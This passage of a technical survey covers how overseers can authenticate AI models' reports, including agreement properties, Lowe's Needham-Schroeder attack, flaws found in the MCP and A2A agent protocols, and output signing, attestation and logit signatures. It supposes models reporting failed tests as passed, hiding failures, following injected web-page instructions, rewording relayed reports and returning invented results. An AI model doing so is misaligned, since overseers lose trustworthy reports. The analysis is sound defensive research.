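Lowe's three stronger levels require the sender to know whom it is dealing with, which is often impossible, for example for a website on an ordinary TLS connection. Wilson and colleagues therefore added two levels for one-way authentication. One-way non-injective agreement lets the sender have any recipient X in mind:

accepted(O, P, m)@i ⇒ ∃X, j: sent(P, X, m)@j

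One-way injective agreement also forbids a second acceptance of m, as before.

One-way agreement and Lowe's weak agreement do not imply each other. If the provider signs its report and the overseer's nonce but not the overseer's name, the protocol satisfies one-way injective agreement but not weak agreement, because somebody else may have passed the overseer's request on as their own. If the provider signs the overseer's name but not the report, the protocol satisfies weak agreement but not one-way agreement, because the attacker can replace the report.

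A report to an overseer usually has this one-way form, because the overseer must identify the provider but the provider need not identify the overseer. Wilson and colleagues study a similar case, in which a medical device must prove to a monitoring computer that it is working correctly. The part of the device that measures its state and signs the result should be as simple as possible, and it may respond without identifying the requester. If a second computer passes on the request as its own, this does no harm, since the device reports the same state and the first computer still receives the answer. According to Wilson and colleagues, one-way injective agreement with a new nonce for each request protects against impersonation, tampering, replay and preplay in this case.

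The same reasoning works for a report on test run 17, because the result does not depend on who asked. It would not work for "we accept your recommendation", because another overseer could take the message as an answer to their own recommendation. To prevent this, the provider has to include the recipient's name in the signed message.

Even one-way injective agreement is too strict for a report that the provider publishes for many overseers. The formula forbids a second acceptance by anyone, so it is false once two overseers accept the same signed text. Each overseer could send a nonce and get its own signed copy. Otherwise, overseers have to rely on one-way non-injective agreement and keep track of repeats themselves.

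### A protocol that depends on a secret number

With signatures, the overseer can identify the provider even if everything they send each other is public. The Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol, published in 1978, instead identifies people by what they can decrypt, so its random numbers have to stay secret. Without the steps for fetching public keys, it has three messages. Suppose the provider P starts a session with the overseer O. P chooses the nonce N<sub>P</sub>, O chooses N<sub>O</sub>, and {…}<sub>O</sub> means "encrypted with O's public key":

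1. P → O : {N<sub>P</sub>, P}<sub>O</sub>
2. O → P : {N<sub>P</sub>, N<sub>O</sub>}<sub>P</sub>
3. P → O : {N<sub>O</sub>}<sub>O</sub>

Each side concludes from the return of its own number that the other is there.

Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed that O's conclusion can be wrong. Suppose P also reports to an outside evaluator, E, who is dishonest. P starts an ordinary session with E, and E uses it to impersonate P to O:

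1. P → E : {N<sub>P</sub>, P}<sub>E</sub>. E decrypts this and learns N<sub>P</sub>.
2. E → O : {N<sub>P</sub>, P}<sub>O</sub>. E claims to be P.
3. O → P : {N<sub>P</sub>, N<sub>O</sub>}<sub>P</sub>. E intercepts this but cannot read it.
4. E → P : {N<sub>P</sub>, N<sub>O</sub>}<sub>P</sub>. E forwards the message unchanged, and P takes it for E's reply.
5. P → E : {N<sub>O</sub>}<sub>E</sub>. P follows the protocol and so reveals N<sub>O</sub> to E.
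6. E → O : {N<sub>O</sub>}<sub>O</sub>. O accepts E as P.

E doesn't need to break the encryption, because P decrypts the secret number and sends it to E. E can also do harm after the session is set up. Earlier papers had suggested that the two parties could include the nonces in later messages to prove their identity. E now knows both nonces, so it could send O false reports in P's name. In Lowe's example, O is a bank, and E asks it to transfer £1000 from P's account to E's.

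Lowe's repair puts O's name inside message 2. In step 4, P would then find O's name in what should be a reply from E, and would stop.

Lowe's *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* describes how a model checker, a program that searches through the possible behaviour of a small system, can find this attack. The search confirmed that the original protocol correctly identifies O to P, but not P to O. It found no attack on the repaired version in a system with one initiator and one responder, each with a single nonce. Lowe then proved by hand that if the repaired protocol could be attacked in a system of any size, it could also be attacked in this small one. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 17 years, despite a published proof of the original protocol.

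Syverson and Cervesato give reasons not to overstate the importance of the discovery. Nobody had ever deployed the protocol, and on their reading of the 1978 paper, its designers had not aimed for weak agreement from O's point of view. P was active during the session, so the protocol does satisfy recent aliveness. Gollmann argued that the attack reveals a flaw if O wants to set up a secure channel with P, but not if O only wants to know that P is active.

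P could avoid the problem by signing N<sub>O</sub> together with O's name, as in Pavlovic and Meadows's challenge and response. If P signed the same nonce in a session with E, the signature would cover E's name, and O would reject it. O would still have to choose an unpredictable nonce, but would not have to keep it secret afterwards. A provider that identifies itself by decrypting nonces has a harder job, because it must make sure none of its servers ever reveals one to the wrong party.

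### Responsibility and credit

*Two Facets of Authentication* (Abadi, 1998) points out that authenticated messages can be used to assign responsibility or to give credit, and that a protocol may serve only one of these purposes. A file server that receives a request to delete a file has to establish who takes responsibility for the request, so that it can check whether that person has the authority to make it. The organizer of a contest to factor a large number needs to know who deserves credit for the winning entry.

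Suppose A creates a temporary key pair, signs the temporary public key with a long-term key and sends it to B. A then signs each message with the temporary private key and encrypts the result for B. B can hold A responsible for these messages, because A has vouched for the temporary key. But an attacker, C, can intercept the temporary public key, sign it with C's own long-term key and send it to B. When A sends an encrypted contest entry, C can forward it under C's name. C cannot read the entry, but B gives C the prize. A can prevent this by including A's name in each message before signing it.

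A protocol can also support credit without responsibility. In another of Abadi's examples, A encrypts a new key and A's name with B's public key, then uses the new key to encrypt messages to B. Anyone could have done this in A's name, so B cannot hold A responsible for the messages. B can still give A some credit, because a stranger who sent a winning contest entry under A's name would only be giving A the prize.

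An overseer who receives "all tests passed" mostly wants responsibility. They can hold the provider to the statement even if the provider has given the harness a temporary signing key. An overseer measuring what a model can do is more interested in credit. If the provider submits a solution to a hard problem as the model's own work, the signature makes the provider responsible for the submission, but a person or a different model may have solved the problem. If the solution is public, anyone who reads it can also sign it as their own, and Abadi remarks in passing that perhaps only secrets are worth claiming credit for.

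Abadi considers only what the two parties conclude for themselves. An overseer may also want to show a signed report to a regulator and have the regulator hold the provider accountable for it. Analysts have studied accountability less often than authentication. In the survey by Tudorache and colleagues, accountability appears seven times among the verified properties and authentication 38 times. They suggest that one reason may be the extra work of modeling the evidence and the judge who evaluates it, as well as the messages.

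### An authentic report can be false

The formulas for agreement place no condition on the content of the message m. If a test fails but the provider reports "all tests passed", and the overseer accepts this report once, injective agreement still holds.

BAN logic makes the missing assumptions explicit. As Syverson and Cervesato explain, the receiver of a fresh, signed statement can conclude that the sender believes it, because the logic assumes that everyone follows the protocol honestly and competently. For the receiver to believe the statement too, the logic requires another assumption, called jurisdiction, that the sender cannot be wrong about the matter. This is reasonable when a trusted server announces a key it has just created, but much less safe when a language model describes its own work. The signature would be valid even if the model had misread the test results or made them up.

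Agreement guarantees that every report the overseer accepts matches one the provider sent, but the attacker can still block a report, and the provider can decide not to send one. An overseer who receives 16 genuine reports of passed tests therefore cannot rule out a seventeenth test that failed, unless they have a way to detect gaps, such as a numbered log.

Agreement also does not show that the key holder behaved as intended, because "honest" in Tamarin's templates means only that the attacker does not have the key. Suppose a harness signs every line a model writes. A web page with hidden instructions might cause the model to report a failure as a pass, or the model might tend to hide failures because of its training. In either case, the harness signs the false line with a key that nobody has stolen, and every assumption of the proof still holds.

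## Automated analyses of the protocols AI agents use

An authentication proof usually concerns two parties who exchange messages directly, such as a provider and an overseer. AI agents (language models that use software tools to carry out tasks) often hand work to each other, so a report may pass through several of them before a person reads it. Since 2024, several groups have published shared protocols for communication between agents, and researchers have begun to check these protocols with automated tools.

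### What the protocols do

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. It gives AI applications a standard way to find and call outside tools, such as a database or a program that runs software tests. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits when it announced a new version in July 2026.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, lets one agent give a task to another, including one run by a different organisation. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the client agent first fetches the other agent's card, a file that lists its identity, skills and address. The client then logs in, sends the task and receives the results. By design, it cannot see the other agent's reasoning or tools.

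*HDP* (2026) describes how a person instructs an orchestrator agent, which divides the job among specialised agents, and these pass some of the work to agents that operate tools. Suppose the overseer asks an orchestrator, A, for the result of test run 17. A gives the task to agent B at a testing company, and B calls the test program through MCP. B sends the report "test run 17 failed, I stopped" to A, which passes it to the overseer. A is a language model, so it may well reword the report before passing it on.

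### Turning a specification into a model

The specifications of these protocols consist largely of prose, in which "must", "should" and "may" indicate how binding each rule is. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, present AgentThread, a tool that turns such prose into a model a computer can check. It works in four steps:

1. People collect the specification, data formats and sample code, and decide which takes precedence if they disagree.
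2. Software extracts the rules that affect security, with machine assistance for the harder passages. It records the source of each rule, whom the rule binds and how strongly, and rejects any record whose quoted passage is not in the document.
3. The rules become structured records of who can act, under what conditions and with what effect.
4. A compiler converts the records into TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the steps between them. If a rule has two possible readings, the model allows both.

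A program called TLC then explores the states that the model can reach within 12 operations. If a state breaks a security property, TLC outputs the steps that led to it. The researchers replay those steps on real software where they can.

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, an earlier paper on the same approach, write two of the properties as

delegation[A][B] ⊆ original_caps[A]

audit_count ≥ msg_count

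The first line means that A can pass on to B only powers that A was given. The second means that the log always has at least as many records as there have been messages.

AgentThread models a Dolev-Yao attacker who can also plant instructions in text that an agent will read, exaggerate what an agent or tool can do, and extend delegated authority beyond its original limits. *InterSAGE* (2026), which proposes its own protocol, assumes a similar attacker, who can control an agent's behaviour but cannot extract its private key. These additions cover misled agents, which ordinary agreement proofs leave out.

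Zheng and colleagues also assume working transport security, meaning that each connection is encrypted and authenticated. Their results therefore cover failures that arise from the participants and the text they exchange. They do not show whether an outsider could forge a message on the connection between two agents.

### Identity, audit records and provenance

AgentThread applied 11 checks to each of five protocols. Of the 55 combinations, 35 produced a finding, ten passed, and ten did not apply or went unchecked. Zheng and colleagues also ran 80 tests on developer kits and sample servers. They count 12 of the 35 findings as confirmed by these tests, but their list of test outcomes shows 20 failures in both specification and software, so the exact number of confirmed findings is unclear.

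Zheng and colleagues call a finding a violation only if the specification uses the word "must", so only some of the 35 findings are violations. The others concern recommendations that developers can ignore, or protections absent from the specification. For example, MCP recommends logging security events, and A2A does not require a log at all.

Three of the checks bear directly on where a message came from:

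| Protocol | Verifiable identity | Limits on delegation | Complete audit records |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Gap | Not applicable | Gap |
| A2A | Pass | Gap | Gap |
| Agent Network Protocol | Pass | Not applicable | Gap |
| Agent Communication Protocol | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| Agent Client Protocol | Not applicable | Not applicable | Gap |

All five protocols fail the audit check, although it is easy to pass. Zheng and Zhang's version of the property only compares the number of records with the number of messages, so a log full of false entries would satisfy it. An overseer who wants to trace a report to its source cannot rely on any of these protocols to guarantee that a record exists.

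The team then modelled eight combinations of protocols and checked 43 security requirements that span the boundary between them. Thirty of the requirements failed. For instance, when software passes the result of an MCP tool into an A2A task, neither protocol's audit rules cover that software, so the log has a gap at the point of transfer. When one MCP server relays the output of another, the agent that receives it may be unable to tell where the content originated. Most of the evidence for these 30 failures comes from the models alone, since the team tested software for only two of the eight combinations.

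The Agent Network Protocol did best on identity. It identifies agents cryptographically, and its developer kit enforces the check. But when the team combined it with MCP and with A2A, three of four requirements failed in each pairing. An agent can prove its identity and still pass on manipulated text or delegate more authority than it received.

Zheng and colleagues studied the November 2025 version of MCP. The July 2026 version has no protocol-level sessions, so findings about what happens when a session closes may no longer apply in the same form. The new version also standardises the names of tracing fields. According to the Model Context Protocol project, these fields let operators follow a tool call from the original application through the server to whatever the server calls next. They could help an investigator reconstruct a report's route, but they do not prove who wrote the report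 because they are not signatures.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, found that the July version's authorisation rules still provide no record of delegation from one agent to another. Both work for VotalAI, which sells security software for agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) likewise concludes that MCP does not readily address delegation from a person to an agent and then to another agent.

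### How A2A loses the original identity

Lotfi and colleagues examined only A2A. They used language models to break its specification into 929 formal statements, 283 of which describe states or changes of state. After merging duplicates, they had a model with 37 states and 76 transitions. They then had a language model search it for sequences of steps that would defeat one of the specification's security goals.

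In the analysis, the attacker is a participant who has logged in properly and follows every rule, including the optional ones. The specification therefore permits any flaw this attacker can use, and an implementation could follow the specification perfectly and still have the flaw. The analysis found 11 such vulnerabilities.

One weakness of A2A is that it establishes identity separately for each connection, and its messages do not carry the identity of the original user or agent. If a person gives agent A a task, A passes it to agent B, and B passes it to agent C, then C can use the protocol to identify B, but not to find out who started the task or whether B is acting within the limits that person set.

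Under A2A, an agent that lacks permission for a step can pause and ask for it. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that the request can travel back along the chain of agents until it reaches a person. According to Lotfi and colleagues, a request that began with an agent further down the chain then appears to come from the first agent. The protocol gives the person no way to check which agent asked or how many agents the request passed through. If the person grants access, an agent in the middle may be able to keep the credentials and use them for something else.

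A2A passed AgentThread's identity check despite this flaw. As Zheng and Zhang formulate it, the check tests whether each participant has a verifiable identity, not whether that identity stays attached to a message after another agent forwards it.

Lotfi and colleagues confirmed the flaw with a separate TLA+ model. The model checker TLC found a run in which the original identity was lost despite A2A's existing protections. When they added a signed record of the originator and the delegation chain, the required property held. They reported the problem to A2A's maintainers, who are working with them on changes to the specification.

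Agent cards are another vulnerability. A signature on a card can show who published it, but the protocol does not verify that the agent has the skills listed there. A fully compliant agent could claim to be an expert tester, accept a testing task and return invented results.

### Why secure links do not identify the first sender

Suppose B tells A "test run 17 failed, I stopped", and A tells the overseer, O, "test run 17 passed". If M is B's message and M′ is A's, the two steps are:

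1. B •→• A : M
2. A •→• O : M′

Both channels are secure, so O can be certain that A sent M′. But if O accepts M′ as B's report, even one-way agreement fails, because B never sent it. The change happened inside A, so stronger encryption on the connections would not help. O also has to trust each additional agent in the chain.

If B signed M, A would have to forward B's exact words, since B's signature would not match a summary.

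A record of delegation does not replace this signature. Liu (2026), in *OAuth Delegation Chain*, notes that an existing standard for delegated access already lets a token record that A delegated to B and B to C. The token shows how authority passed down the chain, but not that messages sent back up it came from B. Signed results also have limits. In *AIP*'s (2026) proposed protocol, the agent that did the work signs the completion record by default, so the record is only that agent's account. In *PCM* (2026), a service outside the agent's control instead signs evidence of the agent's tool calls.

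### What a model built from prose can establish

Lotfi and colleagues ran their search five times and obtained 17 different candidate vulnerabilities. An automated check rejected one, and three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, removed one duplicate and rejected four because an existing rule already prevented the attack. Excluding the duplicate, the precision is 11 out of 15, or 73.3%.

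A false positive of this kind means the model or the search left out a rule. It does little harm if somebody checks it, and each review took about 15 minutes or less. But an overseer who read only the automated output would have believed in four flaws that A2A does not have.

The paper also gives an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of real flaws that the search found. With a precision of 73.3%, this score implies a recall of 100%. But the reviewers judged only candidates that the search had produced, so the recall figure leaves out any flaw that all five runs missed.

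Lotfi and colleagues tested the extraction on 14 other protocols for which correct models already existed. It recovered 104 of 108 states, but only 210 of 297 transitions. An attack could depend on a missing transition, so finding no attack in such a model is weak evidence that the protocol is safe.

Even an accurate model of the specification may not match the software. MCP's specification requires servers to clean the output of tools before passing it on, but Zheng and colleagues found that the official developer kit does not do so. Their model of MCP also showed a session-level failure that did not occur in the real software, because the layer below compensated for the weakness. AgentThread has separate labels for findings caused by modelling mistakes and those caused by ambiguous wording. According to Zheng and Zhang, ambiguity was most common in the Agent Network Protocol, whose only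 specification is a white paper.

Machine assistance makes it practical to repeat an analysis whenever a specification changes. One full run on A2A cost about $41 in model fees, whereas earlier work on mobile phone protocols took experts about 2,800 hours of annotation. The formal model also affected the results. When Lotfi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, only the specification and asked for attacks, all nine it proposed failed the same checks.

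### Few proofs in Tamarin or ProVerif

Published Tamarin or ProVerif proofs of agent protocols appear to be rare, and neither AgentThread nor the A2A study provides one. Zheng and Zhang preferred TLC because they could convert its output into software tests and wanted to check more than authentication, including consent and logging. Lotfi and colleagues say the network attacker in tools like ProVerif does not fit the rule-abiding participant they consider.

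Neither reason prevents anyone from using these tools to study lost identity. A Dolev-Yao attacker can also take part as a legitimate user, as in Lowe's attack on the Needham-Schroeder protocol. An analyst could treat the agent in the middle as dishonest and check whether the overseer and the first sender still agree on the report. A shortage of expertise may be part of the explanation. *MASTA* (2026) observes that only a small community of specialists can use Tamarin, and presents a group of language models that write Tamarin models from ordinary descriptions of protocols.

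*AITH* (Chen, 2026) presents a new agent protocol and uses Tamarin to verify five security theorems about it under the Dolev-Yao model. A person signs one certificate that sets the limits of an agent's authority, and software then checks each action against those limits. The certificate shows what the person allowed the agent to do, but because AITH saves time by not signing each operation, the certificate cannot by itself show that a later report came from that agent.

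## Designs and prototypes for signing AI outputs

To authenticate a particular report, an overseer needs evidence about the report itself or about the model that wrote it. Researchers and companies have published several ways to supply such evidence. They differ in who keeps a secret and in which possible source they identify:

| Approach | Who holds the secret | What the overseer must trust | What it identifies | What someone must disclose |
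|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on every output | The provider | The provider, to name the right model | The provider's account | The output, and the request if the overseer wants to check it |
| Signed model file | The model's developer | The developer's training and publishing systems | The weights | The model file |
| Notarised connection | An independent notary | The notary and the provider | The provider's server and the agent's declared setup | The parts of the exchange to be checked |
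| Hardware attestation | A chip in the machine | The chipmaker and whoever can physically reach the machine | The code on that machine | The expected hash of the code |
| Ellipse check | The provider and the overseer | Each other, not to forge | The weights | Token probabilities and part of the model's last layer |

### A signature on every output

The provider could sign every reply its models produce. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, and Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, describe how this might work. Both documents are internet drafts, which individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind many internet standards, but neither is a standard. Drafts lapse after six months unless updated. Sharif's, from March 2026, lapsed in October, and Flores's dates from August.

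In both designs, the signature covers more than the reply:

| Subject | Sharif | Flores |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Its hash | Its exact bytes and length |
| Request | Its hash (optional) | Its hash |
| Model | Name, version and a hash of the weights | Name |
| Signer | Deployment and key | Provider, register entry and key |
| Time | Timestamp | Time of signing |
| Replay protection | Nonce and sequence number from the provider | Random number from the requester |

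Under Sharif's scheme, the overseer looks up the key on the provider's website, rebuilds the signed record and checks the signature. The overseer rejects the reply if its timestamp is more than about five minutes off or if its nonce has appeared before, so an attacker cannot get the same reply accepted twice. But the nonce does not tie the reply to one request, because the provider chooses it. If the overseer asks "did test run 17 pass?" twice within five minutes, an attacker can block the first reply and deliver it as the answer to the second.

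The sequence number could reveal missing outputs, but Sharif's checks do not use it. Even if they did, an overseer who sees only some of a deployment's outputs could not tell whether a gap in the numbers was a suppressed report or a reply to somebody else.

Flores has the overseer send a new random number with each request, which the provider must copy into its signature, called a seal. The overseer rejects a seal with any other number and makes these checks in order:

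1. Find the provider the overseer meant to contact in a signed public register.
2. Check that nobody has revoked the provider's entry.
3. Check that the reply has a seal, if the provider has promised to seal everything.
4. Check that the provider signed within five minutes of the reply's arrival.
5. Find the key in the register entry and verify the signature.
6. Compare the provider's name in the seal with the name in the entry.
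7. Check that the entry lists the model.
8. Check that the provider authorised the server that answered.
9. Compare the hash of the request with the request the overseer sent.

The overseer must not take the register entry from the seal itself, because an attacker with its own entry could then send a correctly signed reply that would pass every later check. The promise to seal everything matters because an attacker on the network could remove the seal. The provider also publishes this promise and a fingerprint of its keys under its own internet domain, so somebody who takes over the register cannot add false keys unnoticed. Flores adapted these ideas from email authentication systems.

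If only one of the last two checks fails, the overseer notes it but doesn't have to reject the reply, because a routing service may legitimately pass on a sealed reply and intermediaries often add instructions to a request. Seals can also expose a dishonest router that charges for one model and uses a cheaper one. The cheaper model's seal would show that model's real name, and the router could not forge a seal for the expensive model without the provider's key.

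But the provider can still name the wrong model. Flores says that a seal does not show that the named model did the computation, though a signed false claim at least gives the deceived party evidence. Sharif adds a chain of signed records that links the training data to the weights, the weights to a deployment, and the deployment to each output. If the provider signs every record, the chain shows only that the provider's statements are consistent with each other. The deployment record can include evidence from hardware, which would make that record harder to falsify.

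Sharif also notes that anyone with access to the model can obtain signed outputs for inputs of their choice. Somebody could ask the model to write "test run 17 passed" and receive a genuine signature. An overseer could detect this from the hash of the request only if they could see the request. When an agent writes a report, the request comes from the harness, which would have to disclose it, including any confidential instructions.

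An overseer can use a signature to authenticate a model's reasoning only if the signature covers it, and in Flores's proposal that depends on how the reply is sent. Flores suggests two formats for replies that arrive piece by piece. In both, the signature covers only the answer, not the reasoning or the instructions sent to tools, and a provider would have to publish another format to cover those too. When a reply is sent all at once, the signature covers the whole response, including any reasoning in it.

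If a provider reports a signing key as stolen, Flores's rules invalidate everything signed with it, including genuine old replies, because a thief could backdate a forgery. An outsider cannot tell a real theft from a false report made to disown a reply. Flores therefore recommends that overseers who may need the evidence later keep the result of their check and a copy of the register they used.

No large provider is known to sign its ordinary outputs. Sharif wrote in March 2026 that no production system signed outputs in a way that tied each one to a model version and its training data. In August, Flores knew of no provider that signed its responses. Some services attach a tag to encrypted reasoning, but only the provider can check the tag. Flores has released software that verifies seals, tested with a mock provider, but nobody operates a public register yet.

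### Signed model files

In April 2025, Google announced the first stable version of a software library for signing model files, developed with the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes the method in more detail. A model usually consists of several large files. The developer computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and compare them with the list. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue this way since March 2025.

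Google recommends signing with Sigstore by default. Sigstore is a service that ties each signature to a developer's login and records it in a public log. The developer then has no long-lived signing key for a thief to steal, and anyone can search the log for signatures the developer did not make. The overseer has to trust the service that checks the login.

A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since the developer signed them, but not that they were sound at that point. Google assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. An insider could also alter the model between training and publication, so CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible. A signature also does not guarantee that the model performs well or fairly, although the developer can add signed claims about test results.

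An overseer who runs the model on their own computer can check its files just before loading them and so knows which weights produced the answers, but one who receives replies over the internet has no files to check. Sharif's signed record includes a hash of the weights, but the provider could copy in the hash of the advertised model while running a different one.

### Notarised connections

The overseer needs evidence about the computation to rule out such a substitution. FlashProve can supply this evidence, but it takes far more computation than ordinary serving. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that takes less computation. The system assumes the provider is honest and guards against the host, meaning whoever runs the agent's harness. The paper cites cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

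VET, short for Verifiable Execution Traces, starts from a definition of an authentic output. An agent A consists of a language model and a set of tools. Its execution trace τ records, for each step j, the text y<sup>(j)</sup> that the model wrote, along with each tool input x<sub>i</sub><sup>(j)</sup> and the result. The set of authentic outputs is

L<sub>A</sub> = {m : ∃τ such that τ is a valid trace of A and m is some y<sup>(j)</sup> or x<sub>i</sub><sup>(j)</sup> in τ}.

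A scheme is sound if a host with limited computing power has only a negligible chance of getting the overseer to accept an m outside this set. Grigor and colleagues also require m to come from an actual run, because a host could otherwise write a plausible trace by hand.

The definition does not require the run to be recent or limit how often the overseer may accept its output, so it resembles non-injective agreement. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that a host can replay old proofs. A host could also run the agent ten times and show the overseer only the most favourable report.

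A public Agent Identity Document lists the agent's model and tools and the information needed to verify each one, such as a key. The hash of this document is the agent's identity. Different parts of the agent can use different kinds of proof. Grigor and colleagues show that the combined proof is sound against any adversary that each separate proof can resist.

For calls to a provider's model, the design uses a method called Web Proofs. The host and an independent notary jointly run the host's side of the TLS connection. Neither can complete it alone, and only the host can read the messages. The notary is needed because in an ordinary TLS connection the host shares the keys with the provider's server, so it could have written both sides of any record it showed the overseer. At the end, the notary signs a commitment, a short value that fixes the transcript without revealing it. The host then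 shows the overseer selected parts of the transcript, which the overseer checks against the commitment.

The host can prove that the model's answer is genuine without revealing its password for the service or any confidential instructions. The privacy property, minimal disclosure, requires that the proof reveal nothing about a designated secret beyond what the overseer can already learn from the output and the identity document. Under a stronger version, zero-knowledge, the proof reveals only that the output is authentic. Web Proofs offer selective disclosure, so the overseer still sees some of the transcript.

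Grigor and colleagues also tested a proxy inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor designed to keep other software on the machine from reading or changing what runs there. The proxy relays messages to the provider and signs a record of them. It is faster, but it handles the messages in readable form, so they recommend it mainly for public data. They measured these average times in seconds, using requests of 500 bytes and replies of about 1 kilobyte:

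| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web Proof, 1st message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |

The paper describes the slowdown from Web Proofs as typically less than threefold, but by the 32nd message, four of the five models took more than three times as long with a Web Proof as with a direct call. The delay grows with the length of the transcript rather than the size of the model, because each request repeats the conversation so far. Summarising older messages would limit the delay. In a trading agent the team built, a decision took an average of 5.8 seconds with a Web Proof and 4.2 seconds through the TEE proxy.

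An overseer could ask a host to use Web Proofs today, since the provider does not have to change anything. The overseer has to trust the notary, because a host that obtained the notary's signing key could forge transcripts. A Web Proof shows only that the provider's server sent the reply, not that the provider ran the model it advertised.

### Attesting the machine and its programs

Attestation is a signed statement, usually from special hardware, about which code is running on a machine. According to Grigor and colleagues, current trusted execution environments can run even large language models, so a provider could in principle attest to the program that generates its replies.

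An attestation may cover only the isolated area, called an enclave, and not the application that uses it. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) points out that a malicious application can call a genuine enclave and change its inputs or outputs. The work is not specific to AI, but a compromised harness could similarly give a false test report to an enclave that signs reports.

PRA-TLS extends the attestation to the application in five steps:

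1. A remote verifier sends the enclave a nonce.
2. The enclave passes the nonce through the application to a trusted background program.
3. The background program hashes the application's code together with the nonce. A security chip signs the result along with a record of the software loaded when the machine started.
4. A second enclave encrypts the nonce with a key that only enclaves on the same machine can derive. The first enclave checks the result.
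5. The verifier checks the chip's signature and compares the measurements with the expected values.

The fourth step protects against a relay attack, in which a compromised application forwards the nonce to a healthy machine and returns that machine's evidence. The evidence would have a correct signature, nonce and measurements even though it came from the wrong machine.

Sasaki and colleagues modelled the protocol in Tamarin, with a Dolev-Yao attacker controlling the messages between the enclave, the application and the background program. Tamarin verified that the attacker could not make the verifier accept replayed, altered, forged or relayed evidence. The result assumes the operating system's core, the startup software and the background program are trustworthy. In the prototype, setting up a connection took a median of 1.3 seconds, compared with about 3 milliseconds for ordinary TLS.

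Relying on earlier analyses, Sasaki and colleagues also model the TLS connection to the verifier as secure and leave out the enclave's own attestation. Their protocol extends RA-TLS, and one of the papers they cite for these choices has "Vulnerabilities in Intel's RA-TLS Protocol" in its title. The Tamarin result therefore does not rule out a relay attack on the outer connection.

SC Media UK reported in 2026 that another team had tested seven ways to tie attestation to a connection, and none prevented relay attacks, in which a user verifies a legitimate server but encrypts data for a malicious one. The flaw affected the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. The team used ProVerif, according to Anjuna's blog post *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*. Anjuna, which sells security software for hardware that supports attestation, argues that the fault lies in how the protocols use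 attestation, not in the hardware.

### When an attestation key leaks

Hardware protection has also failed. In October 2025, researchers disclosed that they had recovered attestation keys from current server processors. The attack, summarised in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), required physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment. It worked on Intel machines with the highest trust rating. With a recovered key, the researchers could sign attestations for code running without any hardware protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running unprotected work on graphics processors. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, reports that one forged attestation passed at Intel's highest level even though it contained nonsensical measurements.

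As with any signing key, someone who steals an attestation key can forge attestations that the overseer cannot tell from real ones. If the overseer accepts attestations from any genuine processor, the thief can use a key taken from one server to sign attestations for code on any other computer.

Grigor and colleagues reason that an attacker may be able to read data inside a TEE without being able to change the program. That is true of ordinary data, but an attacker who can read the attestation key can sign a false statement about the program without changing it.

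Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both state that physical attacks of this kind are outside what their products protect against, and AMD plans no fix. Intel updated its lists of revoked keys after the researchers built a program that made false attestations with a genuine key, but a verifier with an old list will still accept those attestations.

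Chuang and colleagues explain that chipmakers expect a data centre's operator to protect the hardware, but many customers use attestation so that they don't have to trust the operator. An overseer checking a provider's claims has the same problem if the provider controls the servers. The overseer could accept only listed processors in places known to be secure, but would then have to trust whoever guards those places.

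### Ellipses in a model's probabilities

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2026), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, use a mathematical pattern that almost all current language models already produce. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every token it could write next. Shortly before this, it scales an internal list of d numbers to a fixed length. If that length is 1, the list is a point x̂ on a d-dimensional sphere. The last layer turns x̂ into a score for each token:

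scores = W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β)

Here W, γ and β are fixed parameters of the model, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The calculation stretches, rotates and shifts the sphere, so the scores lie on a high-dimensional ellipse. Different models have different parameters and so different ellipses. To check an output, the overseer works back from the probabilities to x̂ and tests whether its length is 1.

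The model's design places the scores on an ellipse, apart from the effect of a tiny correction that many models add to avoid dividing by zero. Finlayson and colleagues tested whether the ellipse can be used to tell models apart in practice, using four open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. Each model's outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipse than to any other. The method even distinguished one model from a version saved shortly before its training ended.

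A forger without the model's parameters has to produce a new point on the ellipse. The ellipse's equation has d(d + 3)/2 unknowns, so for a model with d = 4,096, a forger would need about 8.4 million sample outputs to determine them. Finlayson and colleagues show that, in the worst case, finding even one new point takes a number of samples proportional to d². They estimate that, at 2025 prices, the samples would cost about $1,000 for a small OpenAI model and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters.

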